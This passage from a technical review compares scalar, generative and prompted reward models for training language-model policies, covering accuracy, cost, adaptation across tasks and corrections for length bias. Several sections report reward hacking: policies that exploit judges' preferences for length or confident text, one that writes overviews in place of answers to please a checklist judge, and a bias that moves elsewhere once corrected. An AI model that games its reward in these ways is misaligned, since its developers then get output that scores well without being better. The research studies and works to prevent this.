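A generative reward model that compares answers usually ends its judgement by naming the better of two, but GRPO needs a score for each answer. How developers convert these choices into scores matters more than whether the reward model writes a judgement.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same Llama base on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. The generative model, which also learned from the annotators' written reasons, was significantly more accurate at picking the better of two answers. But when they trained Llama-3.1-8B policies with the two reward models, the difference between the policies was much smaller.

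They blame the usual way of converting verdicts into rewards, which pairs each answer with a reference answer and uses the probability that the reward model picks the answer over the reference. Once the reward model has written out its reasoning, the verdict is nearly settled, so the probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. In a related model that graded answers one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. If four answers get 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, their GRPO advantages are about +1.01, +0.99, −0.99 and −1.01, and the policy learns almost nothing about which of the top two is better.

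Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) counts wins instead. In one version, the reward model compares all the answers in a group, and each win adds 0.1 to an answer's reward. Four answers with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins then get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The other version compares each answer with anchors, a fixed set of answers that a reference policy wrote in advance. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval2 for policies that reason before answering. The starting policy scored 27.4%.

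| Reward | With a 3B reward model | With an 8B reward model | Training time (8B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Generative, probability of winning | 31.4% | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Generative, wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Generative, wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 37.5% | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

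On the harder ArenaHardV2, the 8B scalar model's policy scored 7.4% and the last method's scored 11.2%. More computation doesn't explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues spent the same number of queries on repeated probability judgements, the 3B model's policy scored at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval2.

Ranking may account for more of the improvement than the written judgement does. *GOPO* (2026) uses only the order of a scalar reward model's scores, not their size. In its chat experiment, the policy reached standard GRPO's final reward earlier in training, and at that point GPT-5 preferred its answers to the finished GRPO policy's 53% of the time. For summaries, GPT-5 preferred the ranked policy's 50% of the time, so ranking saved training time there without making the policy better. RRC's main comparison doesn't include a scalar reward model with ranked scores, which would have separated the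 effect of ranking from that of the written judgement.

Ranking can turn a slight bias in the reward model into a large advantage. Suppose four answers are equally good and the reward model slightly favors length. The longest answer wins all three of its comparisons and gets the same advantage as an answer that was better by a wide margin. GRPO already enlarges small differences when it divides by the standard deviation, and counting wins within the group discards the size of the differences entirely. Anchors preserve some information about size, because two nearly equal answers will usually beat about the same number of anchors. The AlpacaEval2 results adjust for length, but neither study measured whether ranking made a bias in the reward model stronger in the policy.

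### Checklists against reward models

RRC compares two kinds of dedicated reward model but no prompted judges. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) includes both dedicated reward models and prompted judges. Its policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated two answers to each of a large set of real user requests, and a grader scored them. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps and trained the policy on them with DPO.

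Two of the graders were scalar reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. The others used the same prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In one condition, the judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 under a general prompt. In another, checklist feedback, the reward came from a rubric of yes-or-no questions written for each request, such as whether the text is in Spanish, and the judge scored the answer on each question. Short programs also checked items that language models judge badly, such as how often a letter appears. A weighted average of the item scores decided which answer was better.

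The first three tests in the table measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare general chat answers, with adjustments for style or length.

| Grader | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 77 | 78 | 71 | 43 | 36 |
| Skywork reward model | 76 | 82 | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76 | 84 | 70 | 46 | 38 |
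| 72B judge, general prompt | 75 | 76 | 70 | 44 | 33 |
| 72B judge, checklists | 79 | 84 | 75 | 48 | 37 |

The judge made the policy worse on four of the five tests when given the general prompt, but improved it on all five when given checklists. What the judge was asked to look for therefore mattered more than whether it had been trained to grade. The reward models did better overall than the general prompt, and Skywork did better than the checklists on both chat tests. The paper's title overstates its result, which holds for requests with explicit requirements.

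Some example scores suggest why the general prompt did badly. The judge gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled string of words from several languages, so its scores gave no signal for choosing between them. This is the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues warn about in their mathematical analysis. Skywork had the opposite problem, giving 33.1 and 8.0 to two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense". The checklist gave similar scores to the two sentences and very different scores to the two translations.

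Standard accuracy tests ranked the graders differently. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, both reward models scored above 97 and the checklists scored 88.5. On its safety questions, both reward models scored above 90 and the checklists, which were not designed to replace safety training, scored 71.4.

The judge was also much larger than either reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a grader. The programs explain only part of the result, because removing them lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8, which is still higher than the score with either reward model. Language models grade the two chat tests, so Skywork's lead there may partly reflect preferences it shares with those graders.

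The success of checklists seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that rubrics didn't prevent overoptimisation. Differences in training probably explain this. The checklist study used DPO on a fixed set of answers from the starting policy, so the policy couldn't try new answers during training and learn which ones the judge overrated. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the policy had up to 1,200 steps to do so, and the judge was a smaller model that scored answers without reasoning. The checklist study did find an early sign of the same problem. Some policies learned to write an overview of an answer when the user wanted the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist to discourage this. It is still unclear whether checklists would work in a long GRPO run.

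### What the reward models bought, and at what cost

In Google's experiments, the reward model made a large judge practical to use. Even so, the policy trained on direct feedback from the extra-small judge had a slightly higher win rate against the starting model than the policy trained with the large judge and a reward model, although raters never compared the two policies side by side.

Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned reasoning judge produced a large gain in gold score but little that a user would value. They trained a policy on 32 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours, or 3,840 GPU-hours. They ran the reasoning judge throughout on a second set of four machines, which doubles that figure if the machines were the same size. From the times they report, training the judge would take roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, not counting the labelling by gpt-oss-120b. A prompted reasoning judge of the same size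 would avoid that training but need about as much compute to run. A non-reasoning judge needs far less, because it can return a score in a single token, while the best reasoning judge wrote nearly a thousand.

Comparing answers in pairs further multiplies the computation needed. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a judge that compares every pair in both orders, so each of *n* answers takes part in 2(*n* − 1) comparisons. Eight answers require 56 comparisons, while scoring each answer alone requires eight judgments. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long.

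For RRC, moving from a scalar reward model to a generative one with anchors and voting raised the AlpacaEval2 score by 8 points and the training time by 44%. Generating the anchors took about an hour on 16 GPUs. The anchor method was faster than comparing answers within the group, even though comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons and comparing eight answers with each other takes only 28. The researchers attribute this to preparing the anchors in advance, but that doesn't fully explain the time saved, and the relative times may differ on other systems.

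The checklist experiment had the largest imbalance between grading and training time. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training the policy took about 3. The judge sampled 25 scores for each checklist item. Sampling only five cut the grading time to 40 hours with little loss on IFEval and InFoBench, but gains on FollowBench were less consistent. A scalar reward model needs only one pass over each answer, so Skywork and ArmoRM would have graded the same pairs in a small fraction of the time. That saving and Skywork's better chat results are good reasons to use a reward model when training a general chat model on a limited budget.

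## Whether dedicated reward models adapt better across tasks

Most of the policies described so far learned one kind of task, so their results don't show how well a grader works across many tasks. Researchers can measure adaptability by a grader's accuracy on tasks outside its training, by the labels and effort needed to add a task, or by the results of a policy that learns many tasks at once. A grader can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, moving a prompted judge to poetry takes only a new prompt, but its verdicts on poems may be little better than chance.

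### Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks

The cleanest comparison of scalar and generative reward models is in *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which trained both kinds from the same Llama models on the same collection of preference pairs. The generative models read a grading prompt and two answers and replied "A" or "B", with no written reasoning. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from that collection (in-distribution) and on two out-of-distribution tests, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, the second of which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

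| Grader | Same collection | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Generative, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Scalar, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM, 8B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | not reported | 84.6% | 90.6% |

At both sizes, the plain scalar model did better on familiar data and the plain generative model did better on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The scalar model's training loss is so direct a signal that a capable language model can reduce it by fitting quirks of the training answers. The generative model has to find the verdict in a longer and more varied text, which is harder and makes it more likely to learn patterns that also apply to new data.

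They didn't test that explanation, and the generative model also differs from the scalar model in that it judges both answers together instead of scoring each alone. Learning to return a number may also erode the base model's general language ability. When the team also trained the 8B scalar model to keep generating text, its RewardBench accuracy rose to 77.4%, closing more than half of the gap, but the same change made the 3B model slightly worse.

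The full GRAM model first learns to write pairs of answers to a prompt, which needs no preference labels. Together with label smoothing, this added about 5 points on RewardBench, nearly as much as the switch from a scalar to a generative reward model. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, just above GRAM, and both OpenAI models beat GRAM on HHH-Alignment. These results don't really support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that prompting alone isn't enough, even with a strong model.

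For *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek built both kinds of reward model from Gemma-2-27B, using the same data wherever the formats allowed. Their generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its principles and critique, then scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the table, PPE Preference uses human choices between chat answers, PPE Correctness uses tasks with checkable answers, and RMB is another broad benchmark.

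| Grader | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar, 27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 readings, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

The DeepSeek team reports "severe domain biases" in most public scalar models, meaning uneven accuracy across kinds of task. One Skywork model, for example, scores 94.1 on RewardBench and 56.6 on both PPE tests. But DeepSeek-GRM is uneven too. Compared with a scalar model, it scores 7 points lower on checkable tasks and 11 points higher on RMB, though their averages differ by only 1.3 points. A developer training a policy on mathematics would probably do better with the scalar model.

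The larger gain comes from grading each answer repeatedly. A scalar model gives an answer the same score every time, while DeepSeek-GRM writes different principles on each reading. The team took 32 readings, used another scalar model to discard the weaker half, and added up the remaining scores. This makes grading take far more compute, and the team did not train a policy with the result.

One of the team's ablations comes close to comparing a prompted judge with a dedicated reward model of the same size. A version of the 27B model with general instruction training, but no training to grade, averaged 66.1. Training to grade therefore added about 4 points, less than the difference between that version and GPT-4o.

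A prompted judge may fall short partly because it lacks a suitable list of criteria, as the checklist experiment suggested. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the ordinary Gemma model chose correctly 59.1% of the time. It reached 64.0% when it wrote its own principles first, and 68.0% when it used principles written by GPT-4o and filtered by the researchers. The last figure is inflated because the filter kept principles that had already led to the right verdict on those questions.

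### The cost of adding a task

GRAM's results also give some idea of how many labels a new task needs. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM judged summaries with 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs.

Most of that saving depends on what the model learned beforehand. In a separate test with 5,000 labels, a reward model that started from the ordinary base reached only 56.5%. GRAM's label-free first stage raised this to 71.6%, or to 67.4% when the researchers removed summaries from that stage. A specialist reward model therefore needs far fewer labels when it is built on top of a general one, which is also why *JudgePanel* needs only a few hundred per domain.

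A prompted judge can start grading a new task without labels, but the developer needs some to check whether it grades well. Lee and colleagues, for example, used human labels to choose between grading prompts. A prompted judge may therefore need a few hundred labelled examples, compared with a few thousand for a dedicated reward model. That difference matters to a developer with fifty tasks but hardly at all to one with two.

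### Creative writing

Training a reward model for a single task should help most where prompted judges are weak. Creative writing is a good test because a story has no right answer and a judge can't rely on spotting errors.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit in reply to the same writing prompt, and used upvotes to decide which story was better. The winner had to lead by at least 25% and had to have been posted later, so that it hadn't had more time to gather votes. The team used 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

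The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and small open models agreed 56% to 60% of the time. Scalar and generative reward models trained on the stories, with bases of at most 12 billion parameters, both reached 78%. A generative model that wrote an explanation in the style of GPT-4.1's before choosing did worse, at 72%.

The longer story won in 65% of the original pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. When they trained a small scalar model on about a million pairs without this step, its accuracy levelled off at 70% and it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. A task-specific reward model can therefore learn a length bias from human votes, with no AI judge involved.

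The 5-point lead over Claude also partly reflects the reward models' training on tens of thousands of verdicts from the forum that supplied the test. Claude had to infer the forum's preferences without this training. To test whether the skill carried over beyond the forum, Fein and colleagues had their scalar model rank stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare its highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. The workers tended to agree with the model, but the best and worst of a large batch are easy to tell apart.

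*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tests graders that were not trained on its data. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which both texts are free of serious errors and, in principle, similar in length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner.

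According to the abstract, scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, prompted judges 53.9% and generative reward models 81.8%. The last figure is misleading because it is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%. The generative models average 64.6% when calculated the way the paper averages the scalar models. One of the other two generative models has the same number of parameters as RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B and also reasons in writing, but it scored 56.8% in English, so written reasoning alone can't explain RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's success.

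The scalar average also has problems. One of its four models is a reward model for mathematics, whose English results exactly match those of a much larger Skywork model in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying mistake. The length matching also looks loose, since the English winners vary in length about three times as much as the losers. The result for prompted judges is more reliable. It covers 14 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Opus, and the best of the 14 reached 68.7% in English.

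Results from other benchmarks differ on which kind of reward model suits writing. *RMGAP* (2026) found that a scalar Skywork model did slightly better on writing than on reasoning (67.7% against 65.9%), while a generative verifier did worse on writing (62.4% against 65.7%). It suggests that generative models lose track of the intended style because long texts vary so much in phrasing and format. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), most of the top models are scalar, but generative ones do better on mathematical reasoning, the reverse of DeepSeek's result on checkable tasks. The choice of model and its training data seem to matter more than whether it outputs a number or text.

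*EnGRICH* (2026) trains a generative reward model on a mixture that includes LitBench's training stories, then tests it on LitBench. A high score there would show that training on the task works, but not that the model can adapt to a task it hasn't seen.

### Long answers that need checking

A grader can also fail on a new task because it doesn't know the facts. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a test for this from Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and medical texts. A language model wrote a question about a document and answered it twice, once with the document and once from memory. The answer written with the document counts as the better one.

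| Grader | Search tools? | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prompted | No | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Yes | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | No | 74.6% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | Yes | 75.6% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1, 7B | No | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
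| RM-R1, 7B, trained on this task | No | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward, 7B | Yes | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

Without tools, strong prompted judges scored close to chance on science and medicine. But DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33% on medicine, well below chance, so it must have systematically preferred the answers written from memory. Used as a reward, it would have trained a policy to write unsupported medical answers.

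The two bottom rows share a 7B base and the 27,000 new training pairs, so the 23-point gap between them is a fair measure of what search adds to a trained grader. Search helped the prompted judges much less, probably because they hadn't been trained to recognize when to use it. Hu and colleagues found this hard to teach. Their model stopped searching when they rewarded only correct verdicts, and searched too much when they added a separate reward for searching. They settled on rewarding a search only when the final verdict was correct.

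The 91% probably overstates the benefit. The test questions came from the same procedure as the training data, and OpenReward's tools search Wikipedia, arXiv and a medical database, where it may well find the document that the better answer was based on. On two outside benchmarks it averaged 78.5%, against 78.1% for RRM-7B, which has no tools and was trained on about 15 times as much data. Policies trained on OpenReward's choices also improved modestly. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 45.9% to 48.0% across three knowledge tests, compared with 47.1% when trained on RM-R1's choices.

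### A different reward for each task

The remaining measure of adaptability is how well a policy learns several tasks together. *RLAR* mixes mathematics, programming, translation and chat in one GRPO run, and a GPT-5 agent decides how to grade each question.

The agent's library starts with one general scalar reward model. For each question, the agent uses the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer to decide whether any tool in the library suits the task. If so, it picks the tool whose description fits best.

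If nothing fits, the system builds a new tool. For tasks that depend on style or values, it searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a suitable reward model of at most 10 billion parameters, downloads it and writes the code to run it. For tasks with firm criteria, it drafts up to five schemes and turns the best into a short program. The program might extract the final number from a school arithmetic problem's answer and compare it with the reference, or run test cases for a coding problem. The system then checks that a downloaded model matches its documentation, or that a program runs without errors, before adding it to the library.

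The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this way for 80 steps and compared the results with those from other rewards. The table gives averages over all nine tests and averages without GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, because that test accounts for much of the difference.

| Reward | Llama, all tests | Llama, no GSM8K | Qwen, all tests | Qwen, no GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
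| None (untrained) | 37.8 | 35.0 | 29.1 | 28.8 |
| Best scalar reward model | 31.7 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| Generative reward model (SkyCritic) | 34.1 | 32.7 | 39.1 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 39.9 | 35.9 | 45.9 | 40.1 |
| Rewards picked by hand for each task | 33.6 | 32.5 | 44.4 | 38.0 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 37.7 | 47.2 | 41.3 |

The gains of 10% to 60% reported in the abstract are relative to the untrained policy. RLAR beats the prompted judge by 1.8 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen, and it beats the best single reward model by about 8 points for both.

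GPT-5 beat every individual reward model, which is evidence against the claim that a prompted judge adapts badly, but weaker evidence than it first appears because most of the lead comes from GSM8K. Qwen policies trained with any of the three scalar models scored zero on GSM8K because they put their answers in a box, as another set of mathematics problems requires, while GSM8K's instructions call for a different marker. This is a real failure to adapt, but a few lines of code would prevent it. Without GSM8K, GPT-5's lead shrinks to 2.3 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen.

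GPT-5 also graded the chat test and half of each translation score, which may have favoured the policies it had trained. Programs check the other five tests, which cover mathematics and programming. On those, the GPT-5 policies averaged 21.8 for Llama and 24.5 for Qwen, about a point below the best single reward model in each case, while RLAR's averaged 25.9 and 27.1. Using the best reward model slightly favours reward models in the comparison, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which would do best. RLAR's advantage is clearest on the tasks where it can write a program instead of relying on a model's judgment.

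The experiment is also relevant to inherited bias. Policies trained with GPT-5 as judge wrote answers about a third longer than the untrained models did, while those trained with RLAR wrote answers about 7% shorter. Both used GRPO, so the training method alone can't explain the difference.

The hand-picked rewards did surprisingly badly on Llama. Rewarding correct final answers lowered its GSM8K score from 60.5 to 42.4, although the same reward raised Qwen's to 95.3. Because the same reward can affect two policies so differently, a difference of one or two points in the table is weak evidence.

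RLAR used fewer tokens than the GPT-5 judge (24 million against 120 million) and fewer GPU-hours (72 against 288) because the agent can reuse a tool once it has one. But RLAR relies on developers' descriptions of their own reward models, and according to the paper, some of these descriptions are out of date or could mislead the agent.

A separate test isolated the choice of reward model. On 400 questions from RewardBench 2, the best single scalar model was right 87.2% of the time. An agent powered by GPT-5.1, which chose among 50 such models for each question, reached 90.4%, and perfect choices would have reached 93.5%. Averaging all 50 models' scores gave only 51.5%, worse than picking a model at random, perhaps because the models score on different scales and the widest scale dominates the average.

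### The three families on reward benchmarks in late 2026

Two papers from November 2026 compare prompted judges, scalar models and generative models on the same benchmarks. In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the reward model lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or not. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The model then turns the material differences into a rubric and uses it to grade the answers. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, which also writes a rubric. During training, a second model sees one criterion at a time and checks each verdict, to keep the reward model from choosing a winner first and justifying it afterwards.

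| Grader | Family | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 84.2 | 61.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 86.7 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | Scalar | 90.4 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | Scalar | 93.8 | 67.3 | 80.6 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | Generative | 86.1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | Generative | 87.2 | 75.7 | 81.5 |

The best scalar and generative models have average scores within 2 points of each other. Scalar models lead on RewardBench, and generative models lead on RM-Bench, which penalises graders swayed by style. Generative models can also be very uneven across subjects. JudgeLRM, an 8B model in both papers' tables, scores 86.4 on RM-Bench's mathematics and 54.2 on its chat. That gap is wider than either scalar model in the table has between those subjects.

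These rankings are weak evidence about today's graders. Every prompted judge in the two papers dates from 2024, and neither paper includes the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which *RLAR* treats as the state of the art. The two papers share a first author, training data and most of their baseline figures, so neither independently confirms the other. Hu and colleagues found that the training sets of some generative models, including JudgeLRM and RM-R1, overlap substantially with RewardBench.

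An ablation in *RIGHTDIFF* gives better evidence about adaptation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a partly trained grader only for picking the correct winner raised its RewardBench accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered its RM-Bench accuracy from 73.5% to 71.8%. The rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. The grader had apparently learned shortcuts that worked on RewardBench but failed on RM-Bench. The effect isn't universal, since STEP-GRM's smaller 4B model didn't show the same fall on RM-Bench.

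Both papers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on their reward models' choices. The resulting policies averaged 48.7 and 48.8 across Arena-Hard and two versions of AlpacaEval. Training on a scalar Skywork model's choices gave an average of 47.1, and training on a general prompted judge's choices gave 37.7, below the 40.3 that Qwen2.5-7B scored before DPO. The AlpacaEval figures for the older graders match those in the checklist study, so the prompted judge's poor result is probably the same one reported a second time.

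### The claim under each meaning of "specialised"

Few of these comparisons change only the type of grader.

| Comparison | Same base model? | Same training data? | Other differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain scalar and generative models in *GRAM* | Yes | Yes | The generative model sees both answers |
| DeepSeek's 27B reward models | Yes | Mostly | DeepSeek-GRM writes principles and a critique |
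| Reward models and Claude on LitBench | No | No | Only the reward models learned the forum's taste |
| Model families on WritingPreferenceBench | No | No | One scalar model is for mathematics |
| OpenReward and retrained RM-R1 | Yes | Mostly | RM-R1 had earlier training, and OpenReward has search |
| GPT-5 and single reward models in *RLAR* | No | No | GPT-5's grading prompt includes a reference answer |
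| Families in the November 2026 papers | No | No | Prompted judges from 2024 |

The two best-controlled studies, *GRAM* and DeepSeek's, compare one kind of reward model with another. They support a narrower claim than the surveys make, which is that a scalar reward model can lose accuracy outside its training data and a generative one built on the same base model often loses less.

If "specialised" means trained to grade, the claim holds when the models are similar in size. DeepSeek's ablation and a test of the checker in STEP-GRM both suggest this. In the STEP-GRM test, the finished reward model averaged 79.7 on the two benchmarks with a 4B checker trained to apply one criterion at a time, compared with 78.9 when a prompted 32B model replaced that checker. But a developer who can use a much stronger general model as judge can usually do as well, and *RLAR*'s results give no reason to think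 that a single reward model for all tasks would produce a better policy than GPT-5 would.

The case for dedicated reward models is stronger if "dedicated" means trained for one task. Training on the task helped in creative writing and in long factual answers, where strong prompted judges did poorly. But the benefit doesn't extend to other tasks. When *RLAR* used a translation reward model to grade everything, Llama's average fell from 37.8 to 17.3. A developer with many tasks therefore needs several graders and a reliable way to choose between them. The hand-picked set in *RLAR* scored below the prompted judge on average for both policies.

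No experiment has yet tested the surveys' claim directly. To do so, researchers would need to prompt one copy of a base model to act as a judge and train another copy as a reward model. They would then use each to train a copy of the same policy on several tasks at once, and have people or programs grade the results.

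## Attempts to correct the bias during training

Several groups have tried to correct biased feedback before it reaches the policy. Some subtract a known bias from the reward, some combine judges whose errors differ, and some use a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's errors. Developers can also train a judge to resist bias, as *FairJudge* did, but the evidence that this works comes from audits of fixed answers.

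### Subtracting a length bonus

To subtract a length bonus, a developer needs to know its size, but the judge's verdicts don't separate the bonus from real quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that adding any amount to the quality of every long answer and taking the same amount off the judge's length bonus leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. They checked 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the largest with 6,320 comparisons, and found no information about how much of the preference for long answers came from quality and how much from the bonus.

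Statistical corrections estimate the bonus a judge gives to longer answers by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. On a benchmark built to satisfy that assumption, one such correction raised the share of the best answers found by five cheap judges, including GPT-4o-mini, by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for most of the frontier judges, such as GPT-5.1, which already found them all. Among real summaries that people had scored, longer ones tended to be better, and the same correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

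One way to measure a judge's bonus for length is to write the same content twice, briefly and at length, and have the judge compare the versions. Xu and colleagues found that this recovers the size of the bonus without human labels. The method works only if the extra words add nothing of value, which was true of the deliberately empty elaborations they used but wouldn't be true of a useful example or a warning.

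Subtracting a bonus can have side effects even when its size is known. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a scalar Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to its accuracy, as the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

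Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the length penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which a correction removes one bias from the reward and training then exploits another that is correlated with it. In this case, the policy probably dropped caveats to save words, and reward models tend to score confident text highly.

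The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence made the answers wrong, because shorter answers also leave less room to work towards a fact, which could itself lower accuracy. The penalty was also strong, and a weaker one might do less harm. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens raises the score by 2.7 points, which is more than half the average margin by which a related Skywork model scored better answers above worse ones in the audit of 18 graders. The length penalty in the five-judge medical experiment did no visible harm, but the researchers reported only scores and lengths for that run, so a rise in confidence could have gone unnoticed.

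### Why tests on fixed answers miss a relocated bias

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring whether the reward still rises with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can show whether a bias is gone or has only moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. In their proof, they hold the reward model, the correction and the test answers fixed and vary only the starting policy. Every possible test score stays the same, but the trained policies differ.

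A simplified case shows how. Suppose the features of a policy's answers, such as length and confidence, are normally distributed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them that gives *g* points per unit of length. Removing the length bonus then changes the average of any other feature *f* in the best KL-penalised policy by

$$-\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, f)$$

where the covariance describes the starting policy's answers. With *g* and β both at 0.2 and a covariance of −0.3 between length and confidence, confidence rises by 0.3. With a covariance of zero, it stays where it was. If true quality is also a weighted sum of features, it follows the same rule, and falls when this policy's longer answers tend to be its better ones. The same correction can therefore raise or lower quality, and can do either with or without shifting another bias. A test on some other model's answers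 contains none of these covariances.

A developer can tell the possible outcomes of a correction apart by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing their true quality and the average value of each feature that shouldn't have changed. To save computation, the developer can instead sample many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to classify the result. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more unrelated starting policies. A bias that nobody measures can still grow. The developer also needs a way to measure true quality, which in practice means human grades or questions with known answers.

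Sycophancy is on the list because it is linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore encourage agreement with the user, though it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the GRPO runs.

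A survey of 30 published corrections found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, two of them when the survey team re-tested them. For 12 of the other 25, the papers reported that the resulting policy was better but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other biases. For the remaining 13, the papers didn't measure the policy's true quality. Some of these corrections may work well despite the missing evidence.

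The re-tests show that a correction can pass a standard check and still leave a length bias. One method, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. With all the answers to AlpacaEval's prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers. For three of them, the link with length was stronger than before the correction. When Lamparth and colleagues selected answers with the corrected rewards, chat win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 3.6 points in one of the four.

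### Combining judges

A developer who doesn't know a judge's biases can add a second judge in the hope that its biases are different. Liu and colleagues, who ran the five-judge medical experiment, developed RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), which combines two prompted judges during GRPO.

RaRE uses the probability that each judge assigns to every rating from 1 to 5, not just the rating it returns. It calculates the judge's average rating and the variance *V* from these probabilities, and gives the judge a weight of 1/(1 + *V*). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, while another puts half on 2 and half on 4. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 1, so it gets half the weight of the first. The combined rating is 3.67, compared with 3.5 for an unweighted average.

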